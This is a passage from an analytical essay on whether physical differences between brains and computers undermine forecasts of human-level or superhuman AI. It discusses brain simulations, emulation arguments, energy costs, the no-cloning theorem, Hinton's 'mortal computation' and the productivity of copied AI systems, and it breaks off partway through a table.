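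In *10^14*, Wong, Preissl and colleagues report a larger simulation from 2012, with 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses, which ran 1,542 times slower than real time. It had about six times as many neurons as a human brain but did not produce a human mind, so a large number of neuron-like parts is not enough for intelligence.

Other researchers chose realism over size. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* (2024) describes a model with only 3.5 million neurons but 43 billion synapses, or about 12,000 per neuron. The model represents each area in one half of the human cortex as a small patch with the full density of cells. It reproduced some features of a resting brain, but the researchers had to fill gaps in the human data with regularities found in other species.

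### The two substrates compared

The physical differences between brains and digital computers are easiest to see side by side. The figures for speed and energy are approximate.

| | Brain | Digital computer |
|---|---|---|
| Signal speed | About 1 to 100 metres a second along most nerve fibres | A large fraction of the speed of light along cables |
| Rate of events | From a few spikes a second to some tens in most neurons | Billions of clock ticks a second |
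| Energy use | About 20 watts | About 1,000 watts for one large AI chip of the mid-2020s |
| Memory | In synapses, and perhaps inside cells, within the tissue that computes | Mostly in memory circuits apart from the processing circuits |
| Noise | Synapses sometimes release their chemical at random or fail to release it | Circuits restore each signal to one of two levels |
| Timing | No master clock | A clock keeps the steps of each processor in order |
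| Learning | Synapses change in strength and size, and connections form and disappear | Training changes stored numbers, while the circuits stay the same |

Computer clock speeds rose from thousands of ticks a second to billions within Sejnowski's lifetime and had levelled off by the time he wrote. Designers have since gained computing power mostly by using more processors at once. This makes computers a little more like brains, which have always relied on huge numbers of slow parts working in parallel.

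The difference in energy use is larger for whole machines. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) compared the brain's 20 watts with about 3 megawatts for the supercomputer Roadrunner, a ratio of 150,000 to one. The ratio doesn't measure efficiency, because nobody had compared their results on the same job, and the brain would do far worse than the supercomputer at long division.

Differences in speed and energy are differences in amount, so they are compatible with the degree thesis. The differences in memory and learning are harder to reconcile with it, because they affect what it means for each system to grow. When a brain gains neurons, it gains processing, memory and the ability to learn together, because the same cells do all three. An engineer can double a computer's processors without adding any memory, or double both without changing what its programs have learned. Enlarging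 a brain and enlarging a computer therefore don't obviously increase the same thing, even setting aside their different chemistry.

Noise matters less than timing, because a program can add random numbers wherever randomness is useful. Izhikevich and Edelman's program did this to make synapses release their chemical at random. Timing, however, affects what kind of computing a brain does.

### Neither digital nor analog

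In *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition* (2013), the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini and the biophysicist Sonya Bahar argue that the brain computes, in a broad sense of the word, but is neither a digital computer nor an analog one. People often assume that anything that computes must be one or the other. Piccinini and Bahar's argument depends on the properties of neural signals.

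A digital computer works on strings of digits, which are separate symbols in a definite order. An analog computer works on quantities that vary smoothly, such as voltage. Neurons mostly communicate by trains of spikes, which don't vary smoothly because each spike is separate. According to Piccinini and Bahar, spike trains are not strings of digits either, because they are graded, as smooth signals are. A neuron can fire slightly faster or slower, with no fixed steps in between. They conclude that neural computation is *sui generis*, a kind of its own.

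To write a spike train as a string of digits, with 1 for a spike and 0 for no spike, one has to divide time into slots, and the string depends on their length. Suppose a neuron fires 3, 9 and 13 milliseconds after a starting point. With slots of 5 milliseconds the train becomes 111, and with slots of 2 milliseconds it becomes 0100101. A computer's clock fixes the slot length in advance, but the brain has no master clock to determine which string is correct.

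The choice matters because the exact times of spikes carry information. Panzeri, Ince and colleagues (2014), in *Reading spike timing without a clock*, note that the time between a stimulus appearing and a sensory neuron firing reveals a good deal about the stimulus. Counting spikes over a longer period loses much of this information. An experimenter knows when the stimulus appeared, but other neurons in the brain have no external clock to time the spikes against, so it is unclear whether or how they read the timing.

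Piccinini and Bahar's claim is about typical neural signals, and there are exceptions. Most cells in the retina signal with smoothly varying voltages, while its output cells fire spikes. Moravec estimated the whole brain's computing power from the retina, which is an odd sample for this reason, though his method compared results rather than signals.

Piccinini and Bahar conclude that understanding neural computation requires its own mathematics, and that theories of thought should not take their idea of computing from digital machines. In *Cognitive Science and the Different Kinds of Computation*, Piccinini adds that digital computing is only one of several kinds, which also include analog and quantum computing.

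None of this means that neural computation requires living cells. In a discussion of his views, *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis* (2021), Piccinini says that the rules of neural computation depend on features of signals such as frequency and timing. He calls these features "multiply realizable", meaning that different materials can have them. For example, a pulse of light can arrive early or late, just as a spike can. An engineer could therefore in principle use other materials to build a device that computes as neurons do. A digital computer can also approximate spike trains by calculating the time of each spike, as the IBM simulation did, without itself computing the way the brain does.

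### The objection as an argument

The substrate objection applies most directly to forecasts that rank animals by intelligence and predict that robots will match each in turn, such as Moravec's table. The computer scientist Mark Bishop describes another example, from the engineer Kevin Warwick's *March of the Machines* (1997). Warwick wrote that some robots already had the "brain power of an insect" and predicted that robots with the brain power of a cat would soon follow.

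Nobody in this debate sets out the objection to such forecasts as a formal argument, but Bray's evidence fits the following one:

1. A link between size and performance in one system is evidence of a similar link in another only if there is reason to think that the same thing produces it in both.
2. In animals, extra brain meant extra living tissue, with its own chemistry, memory and wiring that develops through use.
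3. In machines, extra computing capacity means more arithmetic per second and more storage.
4. Nobody has given a reason to think that tissue and arithmetic produce intelligence in the same way.

So the link between brain and intelligence in animals is no evidence for premise 4 of the argument from brain growth.

The first step is sound. Bigger muscles let an animal lift heavier loads, but it doesn't follow that a crane with a bigger fuel tank will lift more. Bray's detailed evidence supports the second step, and the third follows from how computers work. A defender of the degree thesis should dispute the fourth. If what matters about a neuron is the function it computes, and a program can compute that function, then brains and computers might produce intelligence in the same way despite their different materials.

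Even if all four steps hold up fairly well, "no evidence" is too strong a conclusion. Let *c* be the probability that a single principle links capacity to intelligence in brains and machines alike, so that machines will follow the trend seen in brains. Let *p* be the probability that machines will follow such a trend for some unrelated reason if no common principle exists. The overall probability is then

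*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*.

Suppose *p* is 0.3. If *c* is zero, the history of brains makes no difference and the answer is 0.3. The answer rises to 0.37 if *c* is 0.1, and to 0.65 if *c* is 0.5. The physical differences between brains and computers are a reason to set *c* low. To set it to zero, a critic would have to rule out every principle that could apply to both, which Bray does not attempt. His evidence therefore supports a slightly softer version of the weak form of the objection, that the trend in brains is poor evidence about machines.

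The weak form also limits what critics who use it can argue. If brains are a poor guide to what happens when computers grow, they are also a poor guide to where computers will stop. A critic cannot dismiss Moravec's ladder because brains and machines are too different to compare, and then predict that machines will stall because brains needed half a billion years of evolution.

Defenders of the singularity also have reasons to doubt a simple link between capacity and intelligence. In a reply to another critic in the same volume, Kurzweil says that speed and memory are necessary for human-level intelligence in a machine but not sufficient. He cites a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors account for a factor of about 1,000 in this roughly 43-million-fold improvement, and better algorithms account for a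 factor of about 43,000. This is one example from a field that had made unusual progress, but it shows how much performance can improve for reasons that a measure of capacity misses. Kurzweil's position is therefore weaker than premise 4.

### What the strong form would need

To get from Bray's evidence to the strong form of the objection, a critic has to add three premises:

1. Human intelligence requires some physical feature of the brain, and nothing else can do that feature's work.
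2. A digital computer cannot have this feature, or cannot imitate it at a feasible cost.
3. Engineers cannot build a different kind of machine that has it.

Bray's evidence shows that brains have and use proteins, growing connections and chemical signals. The first premise makes a much stronger claim, that nothing could think as well as a person without them. Bray's own concession counts against this. If machines that share almost none of the brain's machinery can match people at any given intellectual task, that machinery is not necessary for those tasks. A critic could reply that it is necessary for combining all the tasks in one flexible mind. Bray lists flexibility and multitasking among the things machines did badly in 2012, but he gives no argument that these depend on the brain's chemistry.

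The computing power needed to simulate a brain is weak support for the second premise, because copying the brain's activity is different from doing what the brain does. Watson, for example, won its quiz without simulating any neurons. *A Computational Model of the Brain Cortex and Its Synchronization* reports that a Japanese supercomputer took 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity in 1 per cent of the brain's network. If the computing power needed grows in proportion to the network, simulating the whole network in real time would take about 240,000 times as much (2,400 × 100). The figure is old, however, and computers have improved since.

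Bray himself gives a reason to doubt the third premise. He suggests that machines may need new kinds of hardware that copy the machinery of cells more closely, and a way of developing them that resembles natural selection. This advice to engineers makes sense only if they might succeed. He also says that a silicon copy of every synapse is out of reach because of each brain's particular history, not because of anything beyond physics and chemistry.

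Bray's remaining doubts are mostly about motives. Animals act from a drive to survive and reproduce, and he thinks machines are unlikely ever to compete directly with living brains unless their design includes some natural selection. His example is a moment when Watson bet the oddly exact sum of $6,435 and the audience laughed. He writes that a competent programmer could have taught Watson within five minutes to bet in round numbers, but could not so easily have made it care that people were laughing. This is a real difference between Watson and its human opponents, but it did not stop Watson from beating them.

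## The reply that only the function has to match

Randal Koene's reply to Bray's *Brain Versus Machine* directly follows it in *Singularity Hypotheses*. Koene argues that a model can leave out most of the proteins, chemical signals and growing connections that Bray describes in living tissue, as long as each model neuron turns the same inputs into the same outputs as the real one. If he is right, the difference between tissue and silicon does not stop a computer from doing what a brain does.

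### Replicating a brain and understanding one

Bray opens his chapter with an exchange at the 2010 Singularity Summit. After Terry Sejnowski said that reverse engineering the brain was within reach, a man on a hospital trolley asked why ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, was still incurable if researchers understood such cells so well. Bray thought this a fair question. Koene replies that the question confuses copying with repair. Reverse engineering means taking a device apart and learning enough to make something similar, which is often easier than mending the original. Engineers can design integrated circuits, for example, but rarely fix broken ones. Repairing a living brain is probably harder still, because changing one part tends to have unexpected effects elsewhere.

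Koene also separates replicating a brain from understanding it. Replication requires collecting enough data from a brain to reproduce what that particular brain does, while understanding requires working out its overall strategy, from the top down to the cells, well enough to build similar systems. Koene says that Bray's arguments concern understanding, and that replication can succeed without it. A critical post in The New Atlantis about IBM's cat-sized simulation makes the same distinction, arguing that Newton would not necessarily have found his theories of mechanics by making a perfectly accurate simulation of a falling apple.

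Koene is only partly right about Bray, who also gives evidence that replication is a long way off. One of Bray's examples is the olfactory bulb, the brain's first stage for processing smells. It is relatively orderly, and good research teams study it, but nobody has a synapse-by-synapse description of its circuits. Modellers know what types of cell it contains and roughly how often they connect, and they fill in the rest statistically. Such a model may behave like a typical olfactory bulb, but it does not replicate any particular one. Koene's evidence on this point is modest. He cites two teams that reconstructed the detailed wiring of individual circuits in 2011, one in the retina and one in the visual cortex, and says the work still needs better measuring instruments.

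### System identification

Koene would leave out the chemistry by using system identification, which means finding a model that reproduces a component's input-output behaviour without copying its inner physics. He answers Bray with the example of microRNAs, which Bray had listed among the things that computer models ignore. A microRNA is a short molecule that reduces how much of certain proteins a cell makes. According to Koene, in many neurons it switches the cell from one mode of behaviour to another, so a model could represent its effect with a single bit.

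To find such a model, a researcher would:

1. Choose which inputs and outputs matter, such as the timing of the spikes that arrive and leave.
2. Record what the neuron does with many different inputs, both with and without the microRNA's effect.
3. Fit one function, *f*₀, to the behaviour in the first mode and another, *f*₁, to the behaviour in the second.
4. Test both functions on inputs that played no part in the fitting.

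The model's output is then *f*ₘ(*x*), where *x* is the input and *m* is the bit. Suppose a certain input makes the neuron fire 10 times a second in one mode and 20 in the other. If the model does the same, and matches the neuron equally well on other inputs, it doesn't need to represent the microRNA, the proteins or the reactions between them.

Koene's other example is the model neuron that Eugene Izhikevich designed, which has only two changing quantities:

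d*v*/d*t* = 0.04*v*² + 5*v* + 140 − *u* + *I*

d*u*/d*t* = *a*(*bv* − *u*)

Here *v* is the voltage across the cell's membrane in millivolts, *I* is the incoming current, and *u* stands for everything that pulls the voltage back down after a spike. When *v* reaches 30, the model neuron fires, and the program resets *v* to a value *c* and adds *d* to *u*. With different choices of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the same two equations reproduce the behavior of cells that fire steadily, in bursts or very fast. No term in the equations corresponds to a particular protein. Koene's bit could enter this model by selecting between two sets of values for *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*.

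The one-bit switch is convincing only if the effect has two modes. If a microRNA changes a neuron's behaviour gradually, the model needs a number with many possible values. Even a one-bit switch needs a rule for when it flips, and finding that rule may require some of the chemistry that the switch was supposed to replace. Bray's evidence about learning raises the same problem on a larger scale. A neuron may respond differently to the same input next month because its synapses have changed. The input-output behaviour that a model has to match therefore includes how past inputs change future responses, as well as how the neuron responds today.

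No experimenter can check every case either. A neuron with 10,000 synapses, each active or silent at a given moment, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible input patterns, a number with about 3,000 digits. System identification therefore works only if neurons are regular enough that a small sample of their responses predicts the rest.

Koene says that a model that correctly captures each neuron's inputs and outputs also captures everything the whole system is responsible for, including a sense of dignity and a sense of humour. He is answering Bray's remark that Watson did not care when people laughed at it. Koene's claim is sound if "inputs" covers everything that affects a neuron, including hormones and other chemical signals as well as spikes. But that makes the models much harder to find than the example of the switch suggests.

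### Chalmers's emulation argument

Chalmers reaches a similar conclusion from more general premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate this machine, there will be AI.

So there will be AI before long, unless something like a disaster or a ban prevents it.

Chalmers uses "AI" to mean artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's, and "before long" to mean within centuries. He defines a machine as a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. He sees no reason to make an exception for the brain, since every other organ seems to be a machine in this sense. He supports the second premise by claiming that a computer can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and that simulating these processes in any machine can emulate it. The third premise is close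 to true by definition, because Chalmers judges both emulation and intelligence by behaviour.

Critics have attacked the first premise in two ways. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. He thought that a human mathematician could see that such a statement is true, and therefore could not be a machine. But the mathematician can be sure of this truth only by knowing that the rules are consistent, and people have no infallible way of knowing that about rules as complicated as a brain's. Other critics hold that something non-physical affects what the brain does. Chalmers has some sympathy with the view that consciousness is non-physical, but he finds little evidence that it affects behaviour in ways that nobody could emulate. He does not treat the matter as settled.

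Bray's evidence matters for the second premise, which is that we *will* be able to emulate a brain by a rough date. The claim that a computer can simulate physics as closely as anyone likes supports only the conclusion that emulation is possible in principle. To argue that it will actually happen, Chalmers relies on the general progress of science and technology, and he reports that most neuroscientists probably find the forecasts of emulation enthusiasts too optimistic.

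### What universality guarantees

The claim about what is possible in principle comes from the theory of computing. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules. He showed that one such machine, called a universal machine, can imitate any other by reading that machine's rules from its own tape and carrying them out. Most computer scientists accept that a universal machine can compute anything that a step-by-step procedure can. An ordinary computer is universal too, except that its memory is limited.

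A computer with enough memory and time could therefore simulate a brain if the brain's behaviour is computable to whatever accuracy matters. In a 1951 radio talk, which *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* quotes, Turing argued that a suitably programmed digital computer would behave like a brain if real brains are a sort of machine. He added that this argument assumes the brain's behaviour is "in principle predictable by calculation", and that one could reasonably challenge that assumption.

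Universality does not make the simulation fast or cheap. A human brain contains roughly 10²⁶ atoms, and programs that follow molecules atom by atom typically advance about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds at a time. Even at one operation per atom per step, one second of brain activity would take

10²⁶ × 10¹⁵ = 10⁴¹ operations.

A supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second would need 10²³ seconds to simulate the brain's microscopic physics, more than 200,000 times the age of the universe. Chalmers's guarantee that a computer can run this simulation is therefore of no practical use by itself. A practical emulation has to leave out nearly all of the physical detail, so it depends on models like Koene's, and universality does not guarantee that good ones exist.

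Quantum computers show how much hardware can matter even when universality holds. Their bits, called qubits, can be in combinations of 0 and 1. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one, and so compute the same functions, but a full description of *n* qubits may need 2ⁿ numbers. For 50 qubits that is about 10¹⁵ numbers, and for 300 it is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A large enough quantum computer could factor very long numbers in a useful time, which no known method on an ordinary computer could do.

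Brains might have an advantage of this type without using quantum effects. Thinking may constantly require some operation that neurons perform easily and chips perform slowly. Chips themselves differ in this way. A graphics processor multiplies large tables of numbers much faster than a computer's central processor, which is better at long chains of steps that each depend on the one before. To argue for the strong form of the objection on this basis, a critic would have to name the operation, show that thinking needs it, and show that no other algorithm gets the same result reasonably fast. Bray does none of this, though his list of what living tissue contains is a good place to look for such an operation.

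Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who wrote *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, gives three reasons for thinking that the brain is not literally a quantum computer. First, the joint states that quantum computers rely on could at the time survive for only a few seconds at most, in laboratories close to absolute zero, and the brain is warm and wet. Second, quantum computers are good at tasks such as factoring, which people do badly and which would not have helped our ancestors on the savannah. Third, he sees nothing about the mind that the hypothesis would explain.

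### Can anyone model a complex system well enough?

Landgrebe and Smith directly attack Chalmers's second premise by claiming that engineers cannot model a brain well enough to emulate it. Their claim depends on their definition of a complex system. Averages over space and time lose essential information about such a system, and its behaviour depends on a long history, not just the last step or two. They say that no known type of mathematical model fits such a system.

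The computer scientist William Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that "cannot" could mean either that nobody now knows how to model complex systems or that no way to model them could ever exist. Landgrebe and Smith claim the second and compare it with the halting problem, the task of writing a program that can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Turing proved that task impossible by showing that such a program would lead to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof. They describe the failures of existing methods and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as authorities who ruled out the revolution in mathematics that modelling complex systems would require. Rapaport answers that nobody could have foreseen calculus before its invention either.

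Rapaport also denies that human-level AI requires such a faithful model. In his terms, a program simulates an agent if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs by any method, and emulates the agent if it also works in the same way. For example, two programs that alphabetize the same list of names by different methods simulate each other without emulating each other. Rapaport thinks most AI researchers need only simulation, and not of any particular person. A machine has to come within the range of human ability, which is wide.

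The simulation also doesn't have to be perfect. People act on incomplete models of the world, and they have to, because a creature that tried to take in everything would never act. People also build engines without being able to calculate every swirl of the fluids inside them. Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who thinks a ladder is the only way to the Moon, proves that no ladder is long enough, and forgets about rockets.

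Landgrebe and Smith deny that they ask for perfection. They say that no one can model even how a foraging parrot copes with a new situation, at any level of exactness, because mathematics captures regularities and complex systems are irregular. Rapaport had some basis for his reading, since their book says that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for a machine that takes over complex tasks from people. But their reply rightly shifts the disagreement to how good a model has to be and for what purpose.

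Their book's best argument on this point is that even an approximate model of a complex system will fail, because its results drift away from reality exponentially. Rapaport takes this to be about how long the calculation would take, but a quick calculation can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a model of a brain starts with a tiny error that doubles every tenth of a second. After three seconds the error is about a billion (2³⁰) times as large, and the model no longer predicts what that brain is doing.

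This would defeat an attempt to predict one person's thoughts, but it matters much less if the purpose is to think as well as a person. If real brains are as sensitive to a single extra spike as Izhikevich and Edelman's simulated network was, then one extra spike this morning would have changed the course of a person's brain activity ever since without making them less intelligent. Weather programs cannot predict whether it will rain on a particular afternoon two months from now, but the storms they simulate for that month can still behave like real storms. Similarly, a brain model could diverge from the brain it copies and still produce sensible thoughts, as long as the errors changed which thoughts it had and not how well it reasoned.

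Whether errors in a simplified neuron would be this harmless is an open question. According to the post in The New Atlantis, small errors might disappear as noise because brains have so much redundancy, or they might build up into wildly different behaviour, as can happen when a computer's processor regularly makes mistakes. Sensitivity to small changes is not enough on its own to determine which would happen.

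### The argument from energy

Paul Thagard, a philosopher, attacks the reply from another side in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* (2022). Substrate independence is the claim that thinking does not depend on any particular type of physical implementation. Thagard argues against it as follows:

1. Real-world information processing depends on energy.
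2. Energy depends on material substrates.
3. So information processing depends on material substrates.
4. So substrate independence is false.

Every real brain and computer needs a power supply, unlike Turing's imaginary machine. Energy is limited and takes work to obtain, and a system that gets too little stops working. A brain runs on glucose, which its blood vessels have to deliver to billions of cells, and a computer runs on electricity. Thagard thinks philosophers who treat minds as abstract programs have ignored this.

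The argument shows that thinking needs some substrate with a source of energy. Substrate independence can still be true, because it claims only that thinking does not need one particular substrate. Every vehicle needs energy from some material source, but that source doesn't have to be petrol. Thagard accepts that the argument is not strictly deductive, because "depends on" may not carry over from one step to the next. He concludes only that substrate independence fails in some important real cases.

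His evidence supports a claim about efficiency. Some engineers build neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain by using many small units that send spikes and keep memory close to where they compute. In early tests, these chips used less energy than conventional ones. This suggests that the brain's organisation saves energy, and it is a good reason to expect that a conventional computer would waste energy running a brain model. But neuromorphic chips are made of silicon, so they gain part of the brain's advantage without living tissue. This counts against the idea that the material itself is essential.

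Energy use matters to the strong form because of its clause about feasible cost. If a machine needed 50,000 times the brain's 20 watts to do the same work, it would draw a megawatt. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $100 an hour, about what some skilled professionals charge. If it needed 50 million times the brain's power, the bill would be $100,000 an hour, and few people would use it. A machine can therefore be much less efficient than the brain and still be useful, but only up to a point. Thagard also allows that engineers might get around the problem by achieving full AI with methods that ignore how human minds work.

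### Can anyone copy a brain's state?

Even with a perfect theory of neurons, someone trying to replicate a particular brain would have to find out what state it was in. Aaronson writes in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* that we don't know whether physics allows this.

His doubt comes from the no-cloning theorem, which says that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Suppose that a device copies 0 correctly, turning it into 00, and also copies 1 correctly, turning it into 11. Quantum processes treat each part of a combination separately, so the device turns the combination 0 + 1 into 00 + 11. A true copy would be two separate systems, each in the state 0 + 1, which multiplies out to

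(0 + 1)(0 + 1) = 00 + 01 + 10 + 11.

This is a different state, so the device has failed.

The theorem doesn't prevent copying a computer file, because a machine can read the file's ordinary bits without disturbing them. It would matter for brains if tiny quantum details sometimes decided whether a neuron fired and the brain amplified the difference until it changed what the person did. In that case, no scanner could collect everything needed to predict the person's choices, or even to give reliable probabilities for them, without destroying the brain. Aaronson says that known physics and biology are consistent with brains being like this or not. He considers believers in the singularity the scientific conservatives in this debate, because they take the usual view of the brain to its logical conclusion. He thinks anyone who calls brain uploading a fantasy should be able to say what in physics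 rules it out.

Aaronson asks how anyone would decide whether a microchip was functionally equivalent to the neuron it replaced. This is a particular problem for Koene, who wants to replicate the unique function of a specific piece of tissue. If a neuron's response depends partly on details that nobody can measure, no test can show that the chip would have responded identically on every occasion. A test could show at most that the chip responds in the same general way.

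Human-level AI is possible if a machine can function in the same general way as a brain. Aaronson himself distinguishes simulating a particular brain from simulating some brain-like entity that could pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to convince a questioner that it is human. The limits on copying apply to simulating a particular brain. An engineer who wants a machine that reasons as well as people do doesn't need to preserve any particular person's unmeasurable details.

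### Same function, different growth

The strong form of the objection assumes that only the brain's own physical features can perform their functions. Koene's reply refutes this assumption if somebody can capture the functions of neurons, or of larger parts of the brain, with a feasible amount of resources. None of the critics has shown that this is impossible. Koene and Chalmers haven't shown that it is feasible either, because universality doesn't establish how many resources it would take, and the one-bit switch is a single convenient example.

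The reply is much less effective against the weak form, because two systems can match in function and still respond very differently to being enlarged. Suppose two devices multiply whole numbers from 1 to 12. One looks up the answer in a stored table of 144 entries, and the other works it out by a rule. They are functionally equivalent, because they give the same output for every input they accept. But to handle numbers up to 24, the first device needs 432 new entries, while the second needs only room for slightly longer numbers. Watching the first device would not have shown anyone how the second would grow, even though their answers had always agreed.

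For the same reason, a computer that did everything a human brain does might gain more from extra capacity than a brain would, or less. The trend in brains would be good evidence about a whole brain emulation if engineers enlarged it the way evolution enlarged brains, by adding simulated neurons that respond and connect in the same ways. It would be much weaker evidence about a chess program or a language model, whose designers never tried to match the function of any neuron. To extend the trend to those machines, a defender of the degree thesis has to show that they share with brains whatever made larger brains more capable.

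## The reply that the physical differences favour machines

Someone can agree with Bray that brains and computers work by different mechanisms and still expect machines to surpass people, because several of the differences favour machines. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon list these advantages in a chapter of Eden and colleagues' collection. They start from a machine that already does intellectual work about as well as a person, and ask how it could outdo everyone. Their list therefore doesn't answer the strong form of the objection, that such a machine is impossible or unaffordable. It is largely compatible with the weak form, because most of the advantages don't depend on any trend in brains.

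Muehlhauser and Salamon do not assume that Moore's law will continue or that better hardware determines progress in software. They also do not assume that a standard von Neumann computer, in which a processor fetches instructions and data from a separate memory, can match human intelligence. If human-level AI needs some other kind of machine, most of the advantages they list still apply. The one exception they note is that if the first self-improving AIs relied on quantum computing, the no-cloning theorem might prevent anyone from copying their states directly.

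### Size, speed, copying and editing

The advantage in size comes from limits that evolution placed on brains. A human brain has 85 to 100 billion neurons, and adding more would require a bigger skull and more food. The owner of a computer can add processors until they fill a warehouse. As a rough indication of the benefit, Muehlhauser and Salamon point out that humans have larger brains than chimpanzees and that brain size correlates with IQ. This argument does rely on the trend in brains, so the weak form of the objection applies to it. They also admit that programmers would have to change the algorithms to use so much hardware well.

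Signals also travel much faster in a machine. Axons, the output fibres of neurons, carry spikes at 75 metres a second or less, so a signal needs at least 2 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. In that time, a signal in a cable can travel about 400 kilometres. Many researchers suspect that slow connections have made large brains less useful than they would otherwise be. But a warehouse-sized computer has a similar problem if it is to run at full speed. A signal takes about 500 nanoseconds to cross 100 metres of cable, and a processor that ticks a billion times a second ticks 500 times while it waits. A designer therefore has to trade size against speed, or let distant parts of the machine work mostly on their own.

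Machines can also take far more steps one after another. If a neuron needs 5 milliseconds for each step, a brain can fit only about 100 successive steps into half a second, though it compensates by doing a huge number of things at once. A processor with a billion ticks a second can take hundreds of millions of steps in the same time. This helps most when each step depends on the one before. For many problems, the best parallel method uses far more computing in total than the best sequential one.

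Copying is possible because a computer stores what a program has learned as digits. Muehlhauser and Salamon's colleague Steve Rayhawk describes AI as "instant intelligence; just add hardware". If one AI learns to earn 10 per cent more than the others per dollar of rented hardware, its owner can replace the others with copies of it, and the whole group becomes 10 per cent more productive. When a person gets a better education, only that person's work improves. Businesses already benefit from this kind of copying, as when the pharmacy chain CVS improves its system for ordering prescriptions and can then install the new version in more than 4,000 stores.

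Editing relies on the same stored digits. In people, magnetic stimulation of part of the front of the brain can improve working memory by temporarily changing how readily groups of neurons fire. With a whole brain emulation, a researcher could change how readily chosen neurons fire, test the result, and go back to the saved version if the emulation got worse. Muehlhauser and Salamon think that an AI with a modular and transparent design would be even easier to edit. An artificial neural network is not transparent in this sense, because its owner knows where each of its billions of weights is stored but not how changing one would affect the system's reasoning.

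Some of these gains aren't gains in intelligence by Muehlhauser and Salamon's own definition. They define intelligence as the power to achieve one's preferences across many domains, divided by the resources used. If an AI gets twice the hardware and achieves 1.5 times as much, its intelligence falls to 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75 of what it was. They accept this in a footnote, saying that extra resources give a machine more "optimization power" rather than more intelligence. Anyone competing with the machine would probably care more about its power than about this ratio.

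### Mortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, explains why learned knowledge can be copied between digital machines but not between brains. Hinton, who helped develop modern neural networks, begins with the principle that software should be separable from hardware. Manufacturers make digital computers so precisely that the same program gives the same results on all of them. What a program has learned can therefore survive the destruction of any particular machine, so Hinton calls such a program immortal.

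The alternative is analog hardware that uses very little power. Applying a voltage *x* to a component with conductance *w* produces a current of *w* × *x*, and currents that meet in a wire add together. The circuit thus does the multiplying and adding that an artificial neuron needs, with far less switching than a digital circuit. But no two such components are exactly alike. A network that learns on one chip adapts to that chip's peculiarities, and its settings would give wrong results on another. The knowledge is therefore lost when the chip fails, which is why Hinton calls this kind of computation mortal. The only way to pass on the knowledge is to train a new machine to mimic the old one's outputs, which he compares to education and calls "a slow and painful process".

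Silicon chips can be mortal in this sense, just as brains are. Machines therefore have the advantage when their software can be separated from their hardware, not simply because they are made of silicon rather than living tissue. Thagard suggests that engineers might imitate the brain's efficiency, but if they save energy by using the peculiarities of each chip, they lose the ability to copy what it has learned.

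They would also need a different way to train it. The usual method, backpropagation, works backwards from an error in the output to calculate how much each weight contributed. This requires an accurate description of the calculation that produced the output, which nobody has for a chip with unknown peculiarities. In CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), a notice for a talk in Cambridge, Hinton promises to describe an algorithm that works without such a description. The simplest method of this kind is to alter one weight slightly and keep the change if the error shrinks. With a billion weights, it would take about a billion trials to learn what backpropagation finds in roughly one pass forwards and one back. Hinton says that backpropagation scales much better than any method yet found for analog hardware.

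Identical digital copies can also pool what they learn:

1. All the copies start with the same weights.
2. Each copy studies different data and calculates how it would change every weight.
3. The copies exchange these changes and take the average.
4. Every copy applies the average, so they all remain identical.

If one of two copies would raise a weight by 0.04 and the other would lower it by 0.02, both raise it by the average, 0.01. After many rounds, every copy has learned from data that only the others saw. People can't do this, because the neurons in one brain don't match up one by one with those in another. Even artificial networks generally can't do it if they have trained separately from different starting points. Two such networks may use different units for the same job, and averaging their weights then produces a network that does the job badly.

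Hinton says this pooling is why chatbots such as GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person. In his abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, he claims that it makes digital systems "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information". A factor of that size is plausible for the amount of data sent. A sentence of 100 letters carries roughly 100 bits of information, while copies of a network with a trillion weights may exchange trillions of bits in each round. But much of this data is redundant, so the ratio doesn't measure how much each side learns. Machines also need more data to learn from. A child learns to talk from millions of words, while a large language model trains on trillions. Hinton has a good case that digital systems can acquire more knowledge than people. Whether they may soon be much more intelligent, as he also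 suggests, depends on what they can do with that knowledge.

### A thousand fast copies

Suppose that a company has an AI that works as well as a skilled person and ten times as fast. It runs 1,000 copies for a year and gets

1,000 × 10 = 10,000 worker-years of work.

This counts only a person's usual working hours, about 2,000 a year. Copies that also ran through nights and weekends would each work 8,760 hours a year and together do more than 40,000 worker-years of work. Muehlhauser and Salamon call such a group a "copy clan". Someone whose salary rises a hundredfold can't buy a hundred times as many productive hours in the day, but a copy clan could use its earnings to rent hardware for more copies.

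A copy doesn't have to be trained again, but it still needs chips and electricity to run. If each copy needed ten large AI chips drawing 1,000 watts each, the clan would draw 10 megawatts, 50 times as much as 10,000 human brains. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $8.8 million a year, or less than $900 for each of the 10,000 worker-years. Buying the 10,000 chips would cost far more than a year's electricity.

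The total of 10,000 worker-years is misleading when some of the work has to happen in order. Suppose a project needs 10,000 worker-years, but one worker has to finish part of it before the others can divide up the rest. The table compares the clan with 10,000 people, who also do 10,000 worker-years of work in a year.

| Part that one worker must do first | 1,000 copies at ten times human speed | 10,000 people |
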